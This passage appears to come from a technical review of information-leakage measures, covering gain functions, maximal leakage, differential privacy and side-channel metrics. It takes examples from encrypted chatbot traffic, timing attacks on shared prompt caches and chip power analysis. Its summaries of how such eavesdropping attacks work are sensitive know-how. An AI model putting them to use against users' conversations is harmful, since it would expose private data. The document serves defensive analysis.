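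Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*. Suppose a measure of how exposed a secret is changes smoothly with the attacker's probabilities, averages over the possible observations, and never falls on average when the attacker makes an observation. Then some gain function reproduces that measure. In economics, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) independently reached a related position in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, which calls a measure of information valid only if it equals the value of news in some decision problem.

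This is a strong argument for stating the gain function openly, since anyone who picks a reasonable-looking formula has implicitly picked an attacker. It does not help choose among attackers, because a formula can meet all the conditions and still describe an attacker who does not exist.

### Scoring what an attacker actually saw

The formulas so far average over everything an attacker might see. Software that watches a running system may need to score the one observation that has occurred, for example to stop a run that has already leaked too much. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) showed that the obvious method, comparing the attacker's position before and after that observation, can go badly wrong.

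In one of their examples, a secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program prints "a" if the secret is 00 and "b" otherwise. An attacker who sees "b" learns that the secret is 10 or 11, with equal probability, so the entropy rises from 0.67 bit to 1 bit. The obvious method, which subtracts the new entropy from the old, gives a leak of −0.33 bit.

The same problem can arise for the blackmailer. Suppose 60% of requests concern health, so accusing everybody gains 20 per user on average. If the topic leak shows "cooking" for one user, the blackmailer leaves that user alone and gains 0. The obvious method scores this observation at 0 − 20 = −20, although it saved the blackmailer from losing 100.

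Soares and colleagues traced the error to the prior, which the calculation used to determine both what the attacker would have done and how well that action would have turned out. They used it only to determine the action. Their measure is the difference in expected gain between the attacker's new and old best actions, with both gains calculated using the posterior. If several old actions were equally good, it averages over them.

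A report of "cooking" is now worth 0 − (−100) = 100 to the blackmailer. A report of "health" is worth 0, because the blackmailer would have accused that user anyway. In the two-digit secret example, the leak becomes 3 bits instead of −0.33.

The new scores still agree with ordinary g-leakage on average. In the blackmailer's case, 40% of observations are worth 100 and the rest are worth 0, which averages 40 per user. The obvious method scores each report of "health" at 80 and each report of "cooking" at −20, which also averages 40. Frankel and Kamenica had proved a similar result for economic measures, showing that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information if both come from the same decision problem.

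Scoring individual observations can also mislead an engineer who compares two systems. Soares and colleagues imagined a health database that answers "yes" or "no" to whether it contains a case of some disease, and gives the true answer two times in three. Its engineers then add a second step that changes half of the "yes" answers to "no". In one run the original system answers "yes", which gives an attacker a 2/3 chance of guessing correctly, and the second step changes the answer to "no", which appears to reduce the chance to 5/9. But if the true answer was "no", the second step has turned the attacker's wrong guess into a right one, even though the added noise is safe on average.

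The new measure handles this case correctly only if the analyst knows which of the two parties is better informed. The result is zero or more whichever party that is, so the analyst cannot tell from the number alone who learned something. Soares and colleagues supported their measure with proofs and small examples. A provider using it on live chatbot traffic would still have to estimate the posterior for each conversation, which is the difficult part.

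### Estimating gains from samples

An analyst who has only samples of packet traces can't rely on counting how often each observation occurs, because almost every trace may appear only once. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that avoids this problem and needs only pairs of secrets and observations.

They treat the attacker as a rule f that turns an observation y into an action. After training such a rule on some of the samples, they test it on n others and take its average gain:

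estimated V_g = (1/n) Σ g(f(y), x)

Ordinary classifiers are trained to predict the right label without accounting for gains, so the method builds the gains into the training data. For each action that would have produced a gain on a sample, it includes copies of that sample labeled with the action, with more copies for larger gains.

The blackmailer's table first needs 100 added to every entry, because a sample can't appear a negative number of times. A correct accusation is then worth 200, a wrong one 0 and doing nothing 100. Each health request therefore appears twice as "accuse" and once as "do nothing", and each cooking request appears once as "do nothing". Among traces that the noisy topic leak reports as "health", three quarters are about health, so there are 1.5 copies of "accuse" and 1 copy of "do nothing" per trace, and a classifier that learns the most common label will accuse.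 Among traces reported as "cooking", there is half a copy of "accuse" and 1 copy of "do nothing" per trace, so it will do nothing. The average gain on new samples should be about 125, and subtracting the prior value of 100 gives the correct figure of 25.

Romanelli and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, if the learning method is flexible enough. They tried neural networks and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training samples. Both were far more accurate than counting when there were many possible observations, and the neural networks were often the more accurate of the two.

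The method also works with newer classifiers, so it could in principle use the traffic samples collected for *Whisper Leak* to estimate the leak's value to any attacker that can be described. But no trained classifier can beat the best possible one, so a weak classifier will tend to underestimate a leak's value.

### If nobody knows the attacker's gains

The most serious objection to this approach is that a provider seldom knows who is attacking, what they want or what they already believe. The attacker's gain can also change after the leak. Alvim and colleagues gave the example of a person's favorite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but could become sensitive if medical researchers link that food to a disease.

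One reply is to calculate the value for several plausible attackers. Besides the blackmailer, the table includes an official who looks for French speakers and has the same payoffs as the blackmailer for right and wrong accusations, and a snoop who gains 100 for guessing the whole request and loses nothing for a wrong guess.

| Leak | Blackmailer | Official | Snoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic leak | 50 | 0 | 25 |
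| Language leak | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Noisy topic leak | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Parity leak | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A provider who considered only the blackmailer would leave the language leak open. When the provider considers all three attackers, each of the four leaks is worth something to at least one of them. The provider still has to decide how much weight to give each attacker, but people who disagree about the weights can now discuss specific questions, such as whether officials are likely to be watching.

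Another reply is to vary the uncertain numbers and see which conclusions survive. Suppose the blackmailer still gains 100 for a correct accusation, but the provider has no idea what a wrong one costs:

| Cost of a wrong accusation | Topic leak | Noisy topic leak | Language and parity leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
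| 300 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy topic leak is useless to the blackmailer at both ends of the table. If a wrong accusation would do the blackmailer little harm, they accuse everybody whatever the leak shows, and if it would do them great harm, odds of three to one are too low to justify an accusation. The topic leak is always worth more than the other three, so a provider who could close only one of the four would not need to know how much a wrong accusation harms the blackmailer. The provider can rely on this only if it is right about what the blackmailer wants.

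The prior needs the same treatment. If only 10% of requests concerned health and a wrong accusation lost the blackmailer 100, a report of "health" from the noisy topic leak would be right one time in four. The blackmailer would do nothing, so the noisy leak would be worth 0, while the topic leak would be worth 10.

An analyst can also infer something about attackers' gains from their behavior. If a blackmailer acts when the odds of being right are three to one, but not when they are even, the blackmailer must lose more from a wrong accusation than they gain from a correct one, but less than three times as much. This gives only a range for the ratio of losses to gains. To estimate their size, the analyst would need other evidence, such as market prices.

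None of these replies protects against an aim that nobody has thought of. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in services where users send a numerical summary of their data instead of the data itself, in the hope that the summary reveals only what the service needs. It measures leakage as the factor by which the summary raises an attacker's chance of guessing some other fact about the user. Earlier researchers had found, for example, that features from a model trained to classify gender also revealed people's race.

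Stadler and colleagues proved that this is hard to avoid if the data never make the correct answer to the service's task completely certain. If a summary doubles the service's accuracy, it also makes an adversary at least about twice as likely to guess some other fact, even if the adversary already knows the correct answer to the task. No training technique can prevent this. The theorem does not apply directly to side channels, which have no intended task, but it is a reason not to protect a short list of secrets and assume the rest are safe. *Whisper Leak* tested for one sensitive topic, but the same packets may be useful to people with different interests. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) and *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) develop measures that take the highest leakage over a whole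 class of attackers, so that the provider does not have to list them.

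## The view that a measure should bound every attacker

A provider that estimates a leak's value to each attacker separately may be wrong about who the attackers are. Some theorists therefore ask how much a leak could help the attacker it helps most. If that amount is very small, the provider doesn't need to identify the attackers.

Attacks on encrypted chatbot traffic show why a provider might want a measure that bounds every attacker. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one topic, while *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack that tries to recover whole conversations. The attack combines several features of the encrypted traffic with a language model that repeatedly refines its guesses, and it recovered prompts and answers with an average success rate of 95%. The study also found the defences in seven mainstream deployments ineffective. A provider that had tested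 its defence only against topic classifiers would have had little warning that whole conversations could be recovered.

### Maximal leakage

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, developed maximal leakage, a measure of this kind for side channels. The attacker sees an observation and makes one guess, which they can check, for example by trying a password. The system's designer doesn't know what the attacker is trying to guess. It could be the whole secret, part of it, or something only statistically related to it, such as the password behind a series of keystroke timings. Maximal leakage is the largest factor by which the observation can raise the chance of a correct guess, over all possible targets, expressed in bits.

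There are infinitely many possible targets, but Issa and colleagues proved that the answer has a short formula:

L = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ C[x,y]

To use it, an analyst takes the largest entry in each column of the channel table, adds these entries together and takes the logarithm.

The proof first shows that no attacker can exceed the formula's value. The probability that any secret produces a given observation is at most the largest entry in that observation's column. So the chance that the observation occurs and a particular guess is right is at most that entry times the chance that the guess was right without the observation. Adding this up over all observations gives the bound. Issa and colleagues then constructed a target that reaches the bound by splitting the more common secrets into many equally unlikely pieces.

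In the topic leak, the largest entry in each of the two columns is 1, so the sum is 2 and the leak is 1 bit. The language and parity leaks are also 1 bit. In the noisy topic leak, the largest entry in each column is 3/4, so the sum is 1.5 and the leak is about 0.58 bit.

These scores match those based on guessing probability because all four requests are equally likely. The two measures differ when some secrets are rare, because maximal leakage depends only on which secrets are possible, not on how likely they are. The earlier classifier flags 90% of conversations about a forbidden topic and 1% of all others, and its leakage based on the best single guess was zero. The largest entries in its two columns are 0.9 for a flag and 0.99 for no flag. They add up to 1.89, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum gives a maximal leakage of 0.92 bits.

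An attacker who wants to guess a user's exact text could benefit that much. Suppose the user sends one of 10,000 equally likely texts, only one of which is about the forbidden topic. Without the classifier, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the text. With the classifier, the attacker guesses the forbidden text after a flag and any other text otherwise, which raises the overall chance of being right to 1.89 in 10,000.

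### What the bound guarantees

Maximal leakage also limits what an attacker can gain, as long as none of their actions can cause them a loss. If the attacker expects to gain V without the observation, they can expect at most 2^L × V with it. The snoop from the previous section, who gains 100 for guessing the whole request, expects 25 without a leak. The limit is 50 with the topic leak and 37.5 with the noisy topic leak, and the snoop reaches both. Issa and colleagues proved that the same limit holds if the attacker makes several guesses, needs only to come close, or decides what to guess after seeing the observation.

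The blackmailer can lose 100 by accusing the wrong person, so the guarantee doesn't apply directly. But a provider that knows the attacker's largest possible loss can add it to every payoff and apply the bound to the adjusted payoffs. The bound on what the blackmailer gains is then 100 for the topic leak and 50 for the noisy topic leak, twice the true value in each case.

A small maximal leakage also rules out a large absolute rise in the chance of a correct guess. If the leakage is L bits, the chance can rise by at most 1 − 2^(−L), which is 50 percentage points for 1 bit and 0.7 points for 0.01 bit. A low score therefore keeps both the ratio and the difference small, which partly settles the earlier difficulty that either one can mislead.

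Issa and colleagues also considered attackers who want to reduce a cost. Their cost-based variant uses the smallest entry in each column:

L_c = −log₂ Σ_y minₓ C[x,y]

For the noisy topic leak, the smallest entries add up to 1/2, so the result is 1 bit. For an attacker who loses 1 for every wrong guess about the topic, the leak would halve the expected loss, from 0.5 to 0.25. For the other three leaks, the sum is zero and the result is infinite, because the leak reduces the expected loss to zero for an attacker who wants exactly what it shows.

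For side channels, Issa and colleagues preferred the version based on gains. If an attacker's chance of guessing a password rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the expected loss from failure falls by a factor of only about 1.001. If the attacker's chance of failure instead falls from one in a billion to zero, the factor is infinite.

### Bounding each observation

Maximal leakage averages over observations, so a provider could get a low score even if a few unlucky users lost a great deal. Zhao, Saeidian and Oechtering (2026), in *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries*, use a stricter measure, pointwise maximal leakage, which gives each observation y its own score:

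ℓ(y) = log₂ maxₓ P(x|y) / P(x)

This is the largest factor by which the observation raises the probability of any secret. It is also the largest factor by which the observation can raise the expected gain of an attacker whose gain is never negative.

In the forbidden-topic example, a flag makes the topic about 89 times as likely, which is 6.5 bits. The absence of a flag raises no probability by more than a factor of 1.0001. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two factors average 1.89, the same as for maximal leakage. This average is a fair summary for a provider that cares about its users as a group, but it greatly understates what a flag reveals about the person who has one.

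Unlike maximal leakage, the pointwise version depends on the prior. Suppose the noisy topic leak reports "health". If half of all requests concern health, the report raises the probability that this request does by a factor of 1.5. If only 10% do, the factor is 2.5, and it approaches 3 as health requests become rarer.

### Differential privacy

A defender who doesn't know the prior can take the worst case over all of them, which leads to differential privacy. Its parameter ε is the smallest number for which

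C[x,y] ≤ e^ε × C[x′,y]

for every observation y and every pair of protected secrets x and x′. For databases, the pairs are usually two versions that differ in one person's record. A stricter form, local differential privacy, covers every pair of secrets, and it fits side channels that could reveal any part of a conversation.

The noisy topic leak is three times as likely to report "health" for a health request as for a cooking request, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Whatever an eavesdropper believed beforehand, one report can shift the odds between health and cooking by a factor of at most 3. The exact topic leak never reports the wrong topic, so no finite ε bounds the shift in odds.

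| Leak | Maximal leakage | Cost-based variant | Differential privacy (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic leak | 1 bit | infinite | infinite |
| Language leak | 1 bit | infinite | infinite |
| Noisy topic leak | 0.58 bit | 1 bit | 1.1 |
| Parity leak | 1 bit | infinite | infinite |

Issa and colleagues proved that ε is never lower than maximal leakage when both use the same units (here, ε is 1.58 bits and maximal leakage is 0.58). They regard ε as the right measure for a designer who will not accept even a rare disaster. If a fault reveals the topic of one conversation in a million and nothing about the rest, its maximal leakage is about 0.0000014 bit, but its ε is infinite. A service with ten million conversations a day would expose about ten topics daily, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those people were discussing.

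This strictness can be a drawback, because a defender who assumes the worst possible prior has to add more noise. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much lower the limit on the leak is when the defender knows that no category of record is extremely rare. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some condition, with enough random noise to give an ε of 1. If every patient has at least a 10% chance of having the condition and at least a 10% chance of not having it, their formula limits the leak about any one patient to 0.84, in the same units as ε. The limit returns to 1 as the assumed minimum chance falls to zero.

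### Bounds for network traffic

Issa and colleagues applied maximal leakage to SSH, a program for controlling a remote computer. SSH sends each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user types it, so the gaps between packets give clues about which keys the user pressed. An earlier attack by Zhang and Wang used these clues to cut the number of passwords to search by a factor of at least 250.

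One way to hide packet timing is to delay each packet by an independent random time. Another is to collect packets and release them at fixed intervals. Issa and colleagues modeled keystrokes as arriving at random and compared the two defenses when both had an average delay equal to the average gap between keystrokes. Over the time it takes to type ten characters, the maximal leakage is about 29 bits with random delays and about 22 with fixed intervals. Lengthening the intervals can bring the leakage arbitrarily close to zero, but random delays of any length leave at least about 14 bits. A chatbot provider that streams tokens in batches faces a similar choice, and these results favor sending the batches on a fixed schedule.

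NetShaper, a system that Amir Sabzi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied differential privacy to encrypted traffic in general. It holds outgoing data in a queue and at regular intervals sends an amount that depends on the length of the queue plus random noise, making up any shortfall with dummy data. Each interval leaks a little more information, so if each has an ε of 1, the guarantee after ten intervals may be as weak as an ε of 10. At that level, the probability of seeing the same traffic pattern can differ between two streams by a factor of about 22,000.

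Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) defined security for language models as indistinguishability. In cryptography, such definitions typically let an attacker choose two messages. The system processes one of them, and is secure if the attacker can hardly do better than a coin toss at telling which. This covers every possible aim, because an attacker who could learn anything useful from the traffic could also use it to tell some pair of messages apart.

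Soleimani and colleagues showed that real services fail their test. Many servers speed up their answers by speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Easy passages therefore arrive in larger bursts. The researchers used packet sizes and timings to infer each token's length and whether the server had used such a shortcut to produce it. They then used this to predict private attributes of users in medical and financial applications. The predictions were right 71–92% of the time on a service running the open-source software vLLM and 50–90% on ChatGPT.

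One successful attack is enough to show that a system is not indistinguishable, but the accuracy figures are harder to interpret. For a yes/no attribute, 50% accuracy could be no better than chance. If both answers were equally likely, 90% accuracy would mean that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Soleimani and colleagues also found that stronger defences made the service less responsive or used more bandwidth.

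### Mirage and the shared prompt cache

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) aims for a provable limit on leaks through a shared prompt cache. An attacker who knows how a victim's prompt begins can test a guess at the next word by sending that beginning plus the guess and timing the reply, because the first token arrives sooner if the cache already holds that text. A provider can prevent this by giving every user a separate cache, but then the server must repeat a lot of work.

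Mirage keeps the cache shared and disguises the timing. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. The first goes through at full speed. If a second follows soon after, Mirage starts delaying that user's replies until about when they would have arrived without the cache, and it delays all later tokens by the same amount. The server works on other requests in the meantime.

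The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The provider has marked the opening as sensitive, Mirage counts all guesses after it together, and the delays have started.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache.
- With the delays, the arrival times of the first token are almost the same for right and wrong guesses, so that no event differs in probability by more than δ between the two cases.

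Each delayed guess then leaks at most δ bits. If the secret has H bits of entropy, all its possible values are equally likely and each of N undelayed guesses leaks at most 1 bit, an attacker who wants to be certain of the secret needs at least this many guesses:

k ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

Yan and Zhang put δ at about 0.06. With one undelayed guess, an attacker would therefore need at least 318 guesses to find a 20-bit secret.

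In tests on three models, Mirage blocked nearly all attempts at three published attacks. On the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, it cut one attack's success rate at recovering the next token from 92.4% to 0.2%. The success rate of an attack on patients' names and conditions fell from 59.4% to 0.4%, and that of an attack using the order of replies fell from 68.8% to zero. For public prompts, the median time to the first token stayed within 1.5% of the undefended server's. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a user flagged for suspected probing waited 418 milliseconds instead of about 150.

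The weak point is the value of δ. Yan and Zhang estimated it by training a classifier to tell delayed right guesses from wrong ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they doubled the score and subtracted 1. They acknowledge that a better classifier could find a larger gap. Their formula also requires the classifier's accuracy, but 0.53 measures how well it ranks one group above the other. Another of their classifiers, which used the gaps between later tokens, scored 0.63 on the largest model. Some of that may be noise, but the same arithmetic would raise δ to 0.26 and cut the 318 guesses to about 75. The theorem covers every attacker, but δ is calculated from an attack's score, which gives only a lower bound on the true leakage.

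The undelayed first guess is nearly useless against a long password, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to know whether somebody has sent one particular prompt. A provider can delay the first guess too, but ordinary users of a sensitive prompt would then also wait about 417 milliseconds on the 8-billion-parameter model.

An attacker can also wait a few minutes between guesses for the count to fall. In an idealized test that reset the count before every guess and kept the victim's text in the cache, this attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang argue that on a real server other users' prompts would push the victim's text out of the cache long before the attacker finished. Their argument is plausible for a busy server but less so for a quiet one.

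### Loose bounds and narrow guarantees

A worst-case bound can be far above any loss that is likely to occur. The 29-bit bound for SSH with random delays would let an attacker become almost 500 million times more likely to guess a password, while Zhang and Wang's attack on undefended SSH gained a factor of at least 250. A better attack might close some of that gap, but probably not most of it. In some cases the bound is useless. If a secret could be any number and the defence adds independent Gaussian noise, maximal leakage is infinite however large the noise.

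The bound is also hard to calculate without a full description of the channel. Issa and colleagues proved that no number of samples is enough to estimate maximal leakage reliably unless the analyst knows a minimum probability for the rarest secret. Even then, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible observations. Packet traces seldom repeat, so an analyst who simply counted them would conclude that each trace identifies its secret perfectly. Issa and colleagues therefore advise engineers to build systems simple enough to analyze.

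These measures also don't reflect how sensitive a secret is. Issa and colleagues point out that revealing whether someone has a stigmatized disease scores 1 bit of maximal leakage, the same as revealing whether they were born on an odd or even day. Differential privacy, which they recommend for such cases, doesn't separate the two either. It would forbid disclosing either fact exactly, since ε is infinite for both. The same would be true of the social security number and postal code in Barreno and colleagues' example.

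A guarantee that holds for every attacker still covers only certain observations. Mirage covers the timing of replies from a shared cache but not packet sizes or token counts, so the eavesdropper in the café could still learn the topic from a service that used it. The guarantee also depends on how the protected secret is defined. *Beyond Indistinguishability* argues that limits on how well an attacker can tell two cases apart are neither sufficient nor necessary to stop a language model from giving up its training data. Such a limit can fall short, for example, because differential privacy usually protects one record at a time. If a phone number appears in 50 records and each has an ε of 1, the guarantee for the number may be as weak as an ε of 50. Correlations between records can cause a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues cite their own earlier result that a differentially private system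 can then leak as much about one entry as publishing it would.

Defenders of worst-case measures can answer that even a very loose bound is useful when it is small. If a provider can show that a conversation's maximal leakage is at most 0.01 bit, no attacker can use the modeled observations to raise their chance of a correct guess by more than 0.7% of its earlier value. The provider doesn't need to know the attacker's aims or beliefs, and it doesn't matter if the true leak is a hundred times smaller. But the limits for separate observations add up, so a hundred such conversations about the same secret could leak as much as 1 bit. A large bound also doesn't show whether a leak is dangerous or harmless. A provider that cannot lower the bound has to find out another way, most commonly by attacking the system and seeing what leaks.

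## The view that leakage should be scored by the best attack found

Makers of bank cards and other security chips have measured leakage this way since the late 1990s, when Paul Kocher and colleagues showed that a chip's power consumption can reveal its secret key. An evaluator attacks the real chip with the best method available and reports how far the attack got. The evaluator does not need a complete table of the channel, and there is little doubt about the attacker's goal, which is nearly always the key. Other laboratories can check the result by repeating the attack.

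### From power readings to a ranked list

A typical attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker records how power readings vary with the key on an identical chip whose key they control. In the second, they measure the target chip and look for the key that best fits its readings. Researchers do the equivalent of the first phase when they send known prompts to a chatbot and train a classifier on the encrypted replies.

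A 128-bit key has far too many possible values to compare, so the attacker usually works on one byte at a time. Each byte has only 256 possible values, which the attack ranks from most to least likely. Evaluators score the ranking in several ways:

- The success rate is the share of attacks that put the true value first. A more lenient version counts an attack as successful if the true value is among the first two, or the first ten.
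- Guessing entropy, despite its name, is not in bits. It is the average position of the true value in the list, which for one byte is 128.5 if nothing leaks and 1 if the attack always succeeds.
- The number of measurements needed is how many power readings the attacker must take to reach a chosen success rate.

A success rate for single bytes can misrepresent how safe the whole key is. If an attack ranks the true value first 90% of the time for each byte, independently of the others, it gets all 16 bytes right only about 19% of the time. But if the true value is always among the top two, the attacker has at most 65,536 keys to try, and an ordinary computer can try them all in a moment.

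### Separating the chip from the attacker

An attack may fail because the chip is well protected or because the attacker is incompetent. In *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* (2009), Standaert, Malkin and Yung therefore proposed two kinds of measurement. Evaluators would compare chips using mutual information, or equivalently the key's remaining entropy after an observation. They would use success rates and guessing entropy to measure how well a particular attacker turns the available information into a key.

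Remaining entropy and attack success rate provably agree in one idealised case, where the noise follows a bell curve and every wrong key is equally easy to tell from the right one. In that case, a chip that leaves less entropy always gives a higher success rate, but no such rule holds in general.

Standaert and colleagues use a toy cipher with 16 equally likely 4-bit keys as their example. The attacker knows the input and takes one noiseless reading. One chip, called the even chip here, has four possible readings, and each leaves four keys. The uneven chip has five possible readings. One leaves nine keys, three leave two keys each, and one identifies the key. Standaert and colleagues calculated the remaining entropy and the chance that the first guess is right, and the other two scores can be calculated from the same readings.

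| Score after one reading | Even chip | Uneven chip |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy remaining | 2 bits | 2.16 bits |
| True key comes first | 25% | 31% |
| True key is among the first four | 100% | 69% |
| Average position of the true key | 2.5 | 3.4 |

An attacker should prefer the uneven chip if allowed one guess and the even chip if allowed four. After more than two readings, the even chip gives the higher success rate with a single guess too, as its lower entropy suggested.

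Noise can reverse the ranking again. When Standaert and colleagues added the same moderate noise to both chips, one reading left 3.42 bits of entropy on the even chip and 3.22 on the uneven one. Readings from the uneven chip have a higher variance (2.28, compared with 1.25), so the noise hides less of the secret. Engineers often use the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance due to the secret divided by the variance due to noise, as a quick score.

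Papagiannopoulos, Glamočanin and Azouaoui (2023), in *The Side-channel Metrics Cheat Sheet*, note that the field has adopted many metrics, and evaluators who choose different ones can evidently rank the same two chips differently. The disagreement matters less for well-protected chips. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, discuss earlier experiments in which training an attack directly for success rate rather than information helped when about 400 measurements were enough to find the key, but not when the attack needed more than 1,000.

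Evaluators also most need a measure of information for well-protected chips, because a full attack on them may take too long. As in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, the number of measurements needed is inversely proportional to the mutual information. De Cherisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, derived the minimum number of measurements needed for any given success rate, however the attacker processes the readings. Béguinot and Rioul (2025), in *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, derived similar bounds for the average and median rank of the true key.

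### Tests that only detect a leak

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know whether anything leaks at all. A common test compares two sets of power readings, one from runs with a fixed input and one from runs with random inputs. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the readings depend on the data. The test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average of each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of readings. Evaluators commonly treat a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as evidence of a leak.

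Suppose the two averages differ by 0.02 and both standard deviations are 1. With 10,000 readings in each set, t is about 1.4 and the chip passes. With a million in each, t is about 14 and the same chip fails. The evaluator can therefore be confident that a chip with a large t leaks, but the leak may be tiny, and it may not help anyone find the key.

The test can also miss a serious leak. Chip designers often use masking, which splits a secret bit into a random bit and a second bit. The second bit equals the secret if the random bit is 0 and the opposite of the secret if the random bit is 1. Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so a test that examines one moment at a time finds nothing. But an attacker can recover the secret by combining readings from the two moments when the chip handles these bits.

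Neural networks have become good at finding such combinations. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) describes deep learning as a growing threat to protections and evaluations designed with weaker attacks in mind. Networks can work on the raw data, whereas older attacks usually assumed the noise had a simple distribution and needed an expert to select the useful readings.

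However, a network that finds the key has not necessarily found every leak. If ten readings carry the same clue, the network may rely on only two of them, and a designer who fixes those two will leave the other eight. Common methods for explaining a network's predictions can also miss leaks. They often hide one reading at a time and measure how much worse the predictions get, but the predictions hardly change if other readings carry the same clue.

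Gammell and colleagues instead trained classifiers to work with many readings missing, while a second part of the program learned which erasures would most reduce the classifiers' accuracy. Because this second part could erase only a limited amount, it concentrated on the leakiest readings. The result is more useful to a designer than a single success rate, which doesn't identify the part of the chip that needs fixing.

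### The information an imperfect attacker gets

Evaluators would like to know the true mutual information, but they have only a model of how the readings depend on the key. Perceived information measures how much that model can extract. With X for the secret and Y for the observation, it is

PI = H(X) + Σ p(x,y) log₂ m(x|y)

where p(x,y) is the true probability of each combination and m(x|y) is the probability the model gives to the secret x after observation y. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the formula gives the mutual information. Otherwise it gives less, because wrong probabilities can only lower the average of the logarithm.

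The noisy topic leak, for example, reports the right topic 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bit. Suppose several attackers see the same reports but disagree about how reliable the reports are. The last column of the table shows how much information each attacker would expect to get if their own belief were true, which evaluators call hypothetical information.

| Believed reliability | Perceived information | Hypothetical information |
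|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 bit | 0.03 bit |
| 75% (correct) | 0.19 bit | 0.19 bit |
| 90% | 0.06 bit | 0.53 bit |
| 95% | −0.14 bit | 0.71 bit |

The attacker who believes the reports are 95% reliable has a negative score, so their probabilities are worse than if they had ignored the reports. Yet all four attackers would name the same topic after each report and be right 75% of the time. Perceived information penalises overconfidence, which matters to an attacker who will combine many reports but not to one who makes a single guess.

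Because perceived information never exceeds the mutual information, it can prove that a leak is at least a certain size, but not that a leak is small. Masure and colleagues found realistic cases in which hypothetical information does not cap what a given kind of model can extract, although evaluators had hoped it would. The first row of the table shows how this can happen, since an attacker who is too cautious gets more information than they expect.

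Their replacement, training information, scores a model on the same measurements it was trained on. A model usually does better on these than on new ones. If the evaluator trains the model in the right way, this score is an upper limit on what any model of that kind could extract, however many measurements the evaluator collected. Suppose a model scores 0.05 bit on new measurements and 0.06 bit on its training set. More measurements could then add only about 0.01 bit, so the evaluator may reasonably stop collecting them.

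The limit applies only to that kind of model, and a different kind might extract much more. Masure and colleagues point out that even the best score possible for a kind of model may be below the true mutual information. They also proved that, for some common types of neural network, the error from having too few measurements shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of measurements, ignoring slowly growing factors. Halving this bound on the error therefore takes about four times as many measurements. With the alternative that makes no assumptions about the shape of the leak, the error grows exponentially with the number of readings per measurement, so that method soon becomes impractical.

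### Information that takes work to extract

A model may also fall short because the necessary calculation is too hard for anyone to do. Yao studied this problem in work that Barreno and colleagues had suggested as a possible starting point for a theory.

Shannon's entropy is roughly the shortest average length to which anyone could compress a message and still recover it. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) explains that Yao's version also requires both the compression and the recovery to be efficient. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a program stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The result has at most 128 bits of entropy, since the seed determines all of it. But if the program is a cryptographically secure generator, no efficient method can compress the million bits noticeably. In *Computational entropy*, Vadhan (2019) uses this gap between real and computational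 entropy to construct several cryptographic tools.

Computational entropy can also be defined by how hard a secret is to predict, or by how hard its distribution is to tell from a more random one. According to *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013), leakage researchers have tended to use the second definition. All these definitions suit proofs about ciphers better than measurements of a running system, because "any efficient method" covers far more than anyone can test.

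Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea measurable by naming the methods an observer may use. Let V be a set of prediction rules, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The uncertainty that remains for an observer limited to V is

H_V(X|Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(x|y)

where f(x|y) is the probability that rule f gives to the true secret x after observation y. Usable information is the amount by which the observation reduces that uncertainty:

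I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

If V contains every possible rule, this quantity is mutual information. If V contains only one kind of trainable model and the attacker already knows the prior, it is the highest perceived information that a model of that kind could reach.

Suppose a chatbot sent an even number of packets for every health answer and an odd number for every cooking answer. The packet count would carry 1 bit about the topic. But an eavesdropper who could only use rules such as "more than 40 packets means health" would learn almost nothing, because even and odd numbers alternate. If the eavesdropper first divided each count by two and kept only the remainder, they could recover the whole bit with the same kind of rule.

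Processing can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Both descriptions fit how attackers behave, since almost none of the text in an encrypted email is usable until someone decrypts it.

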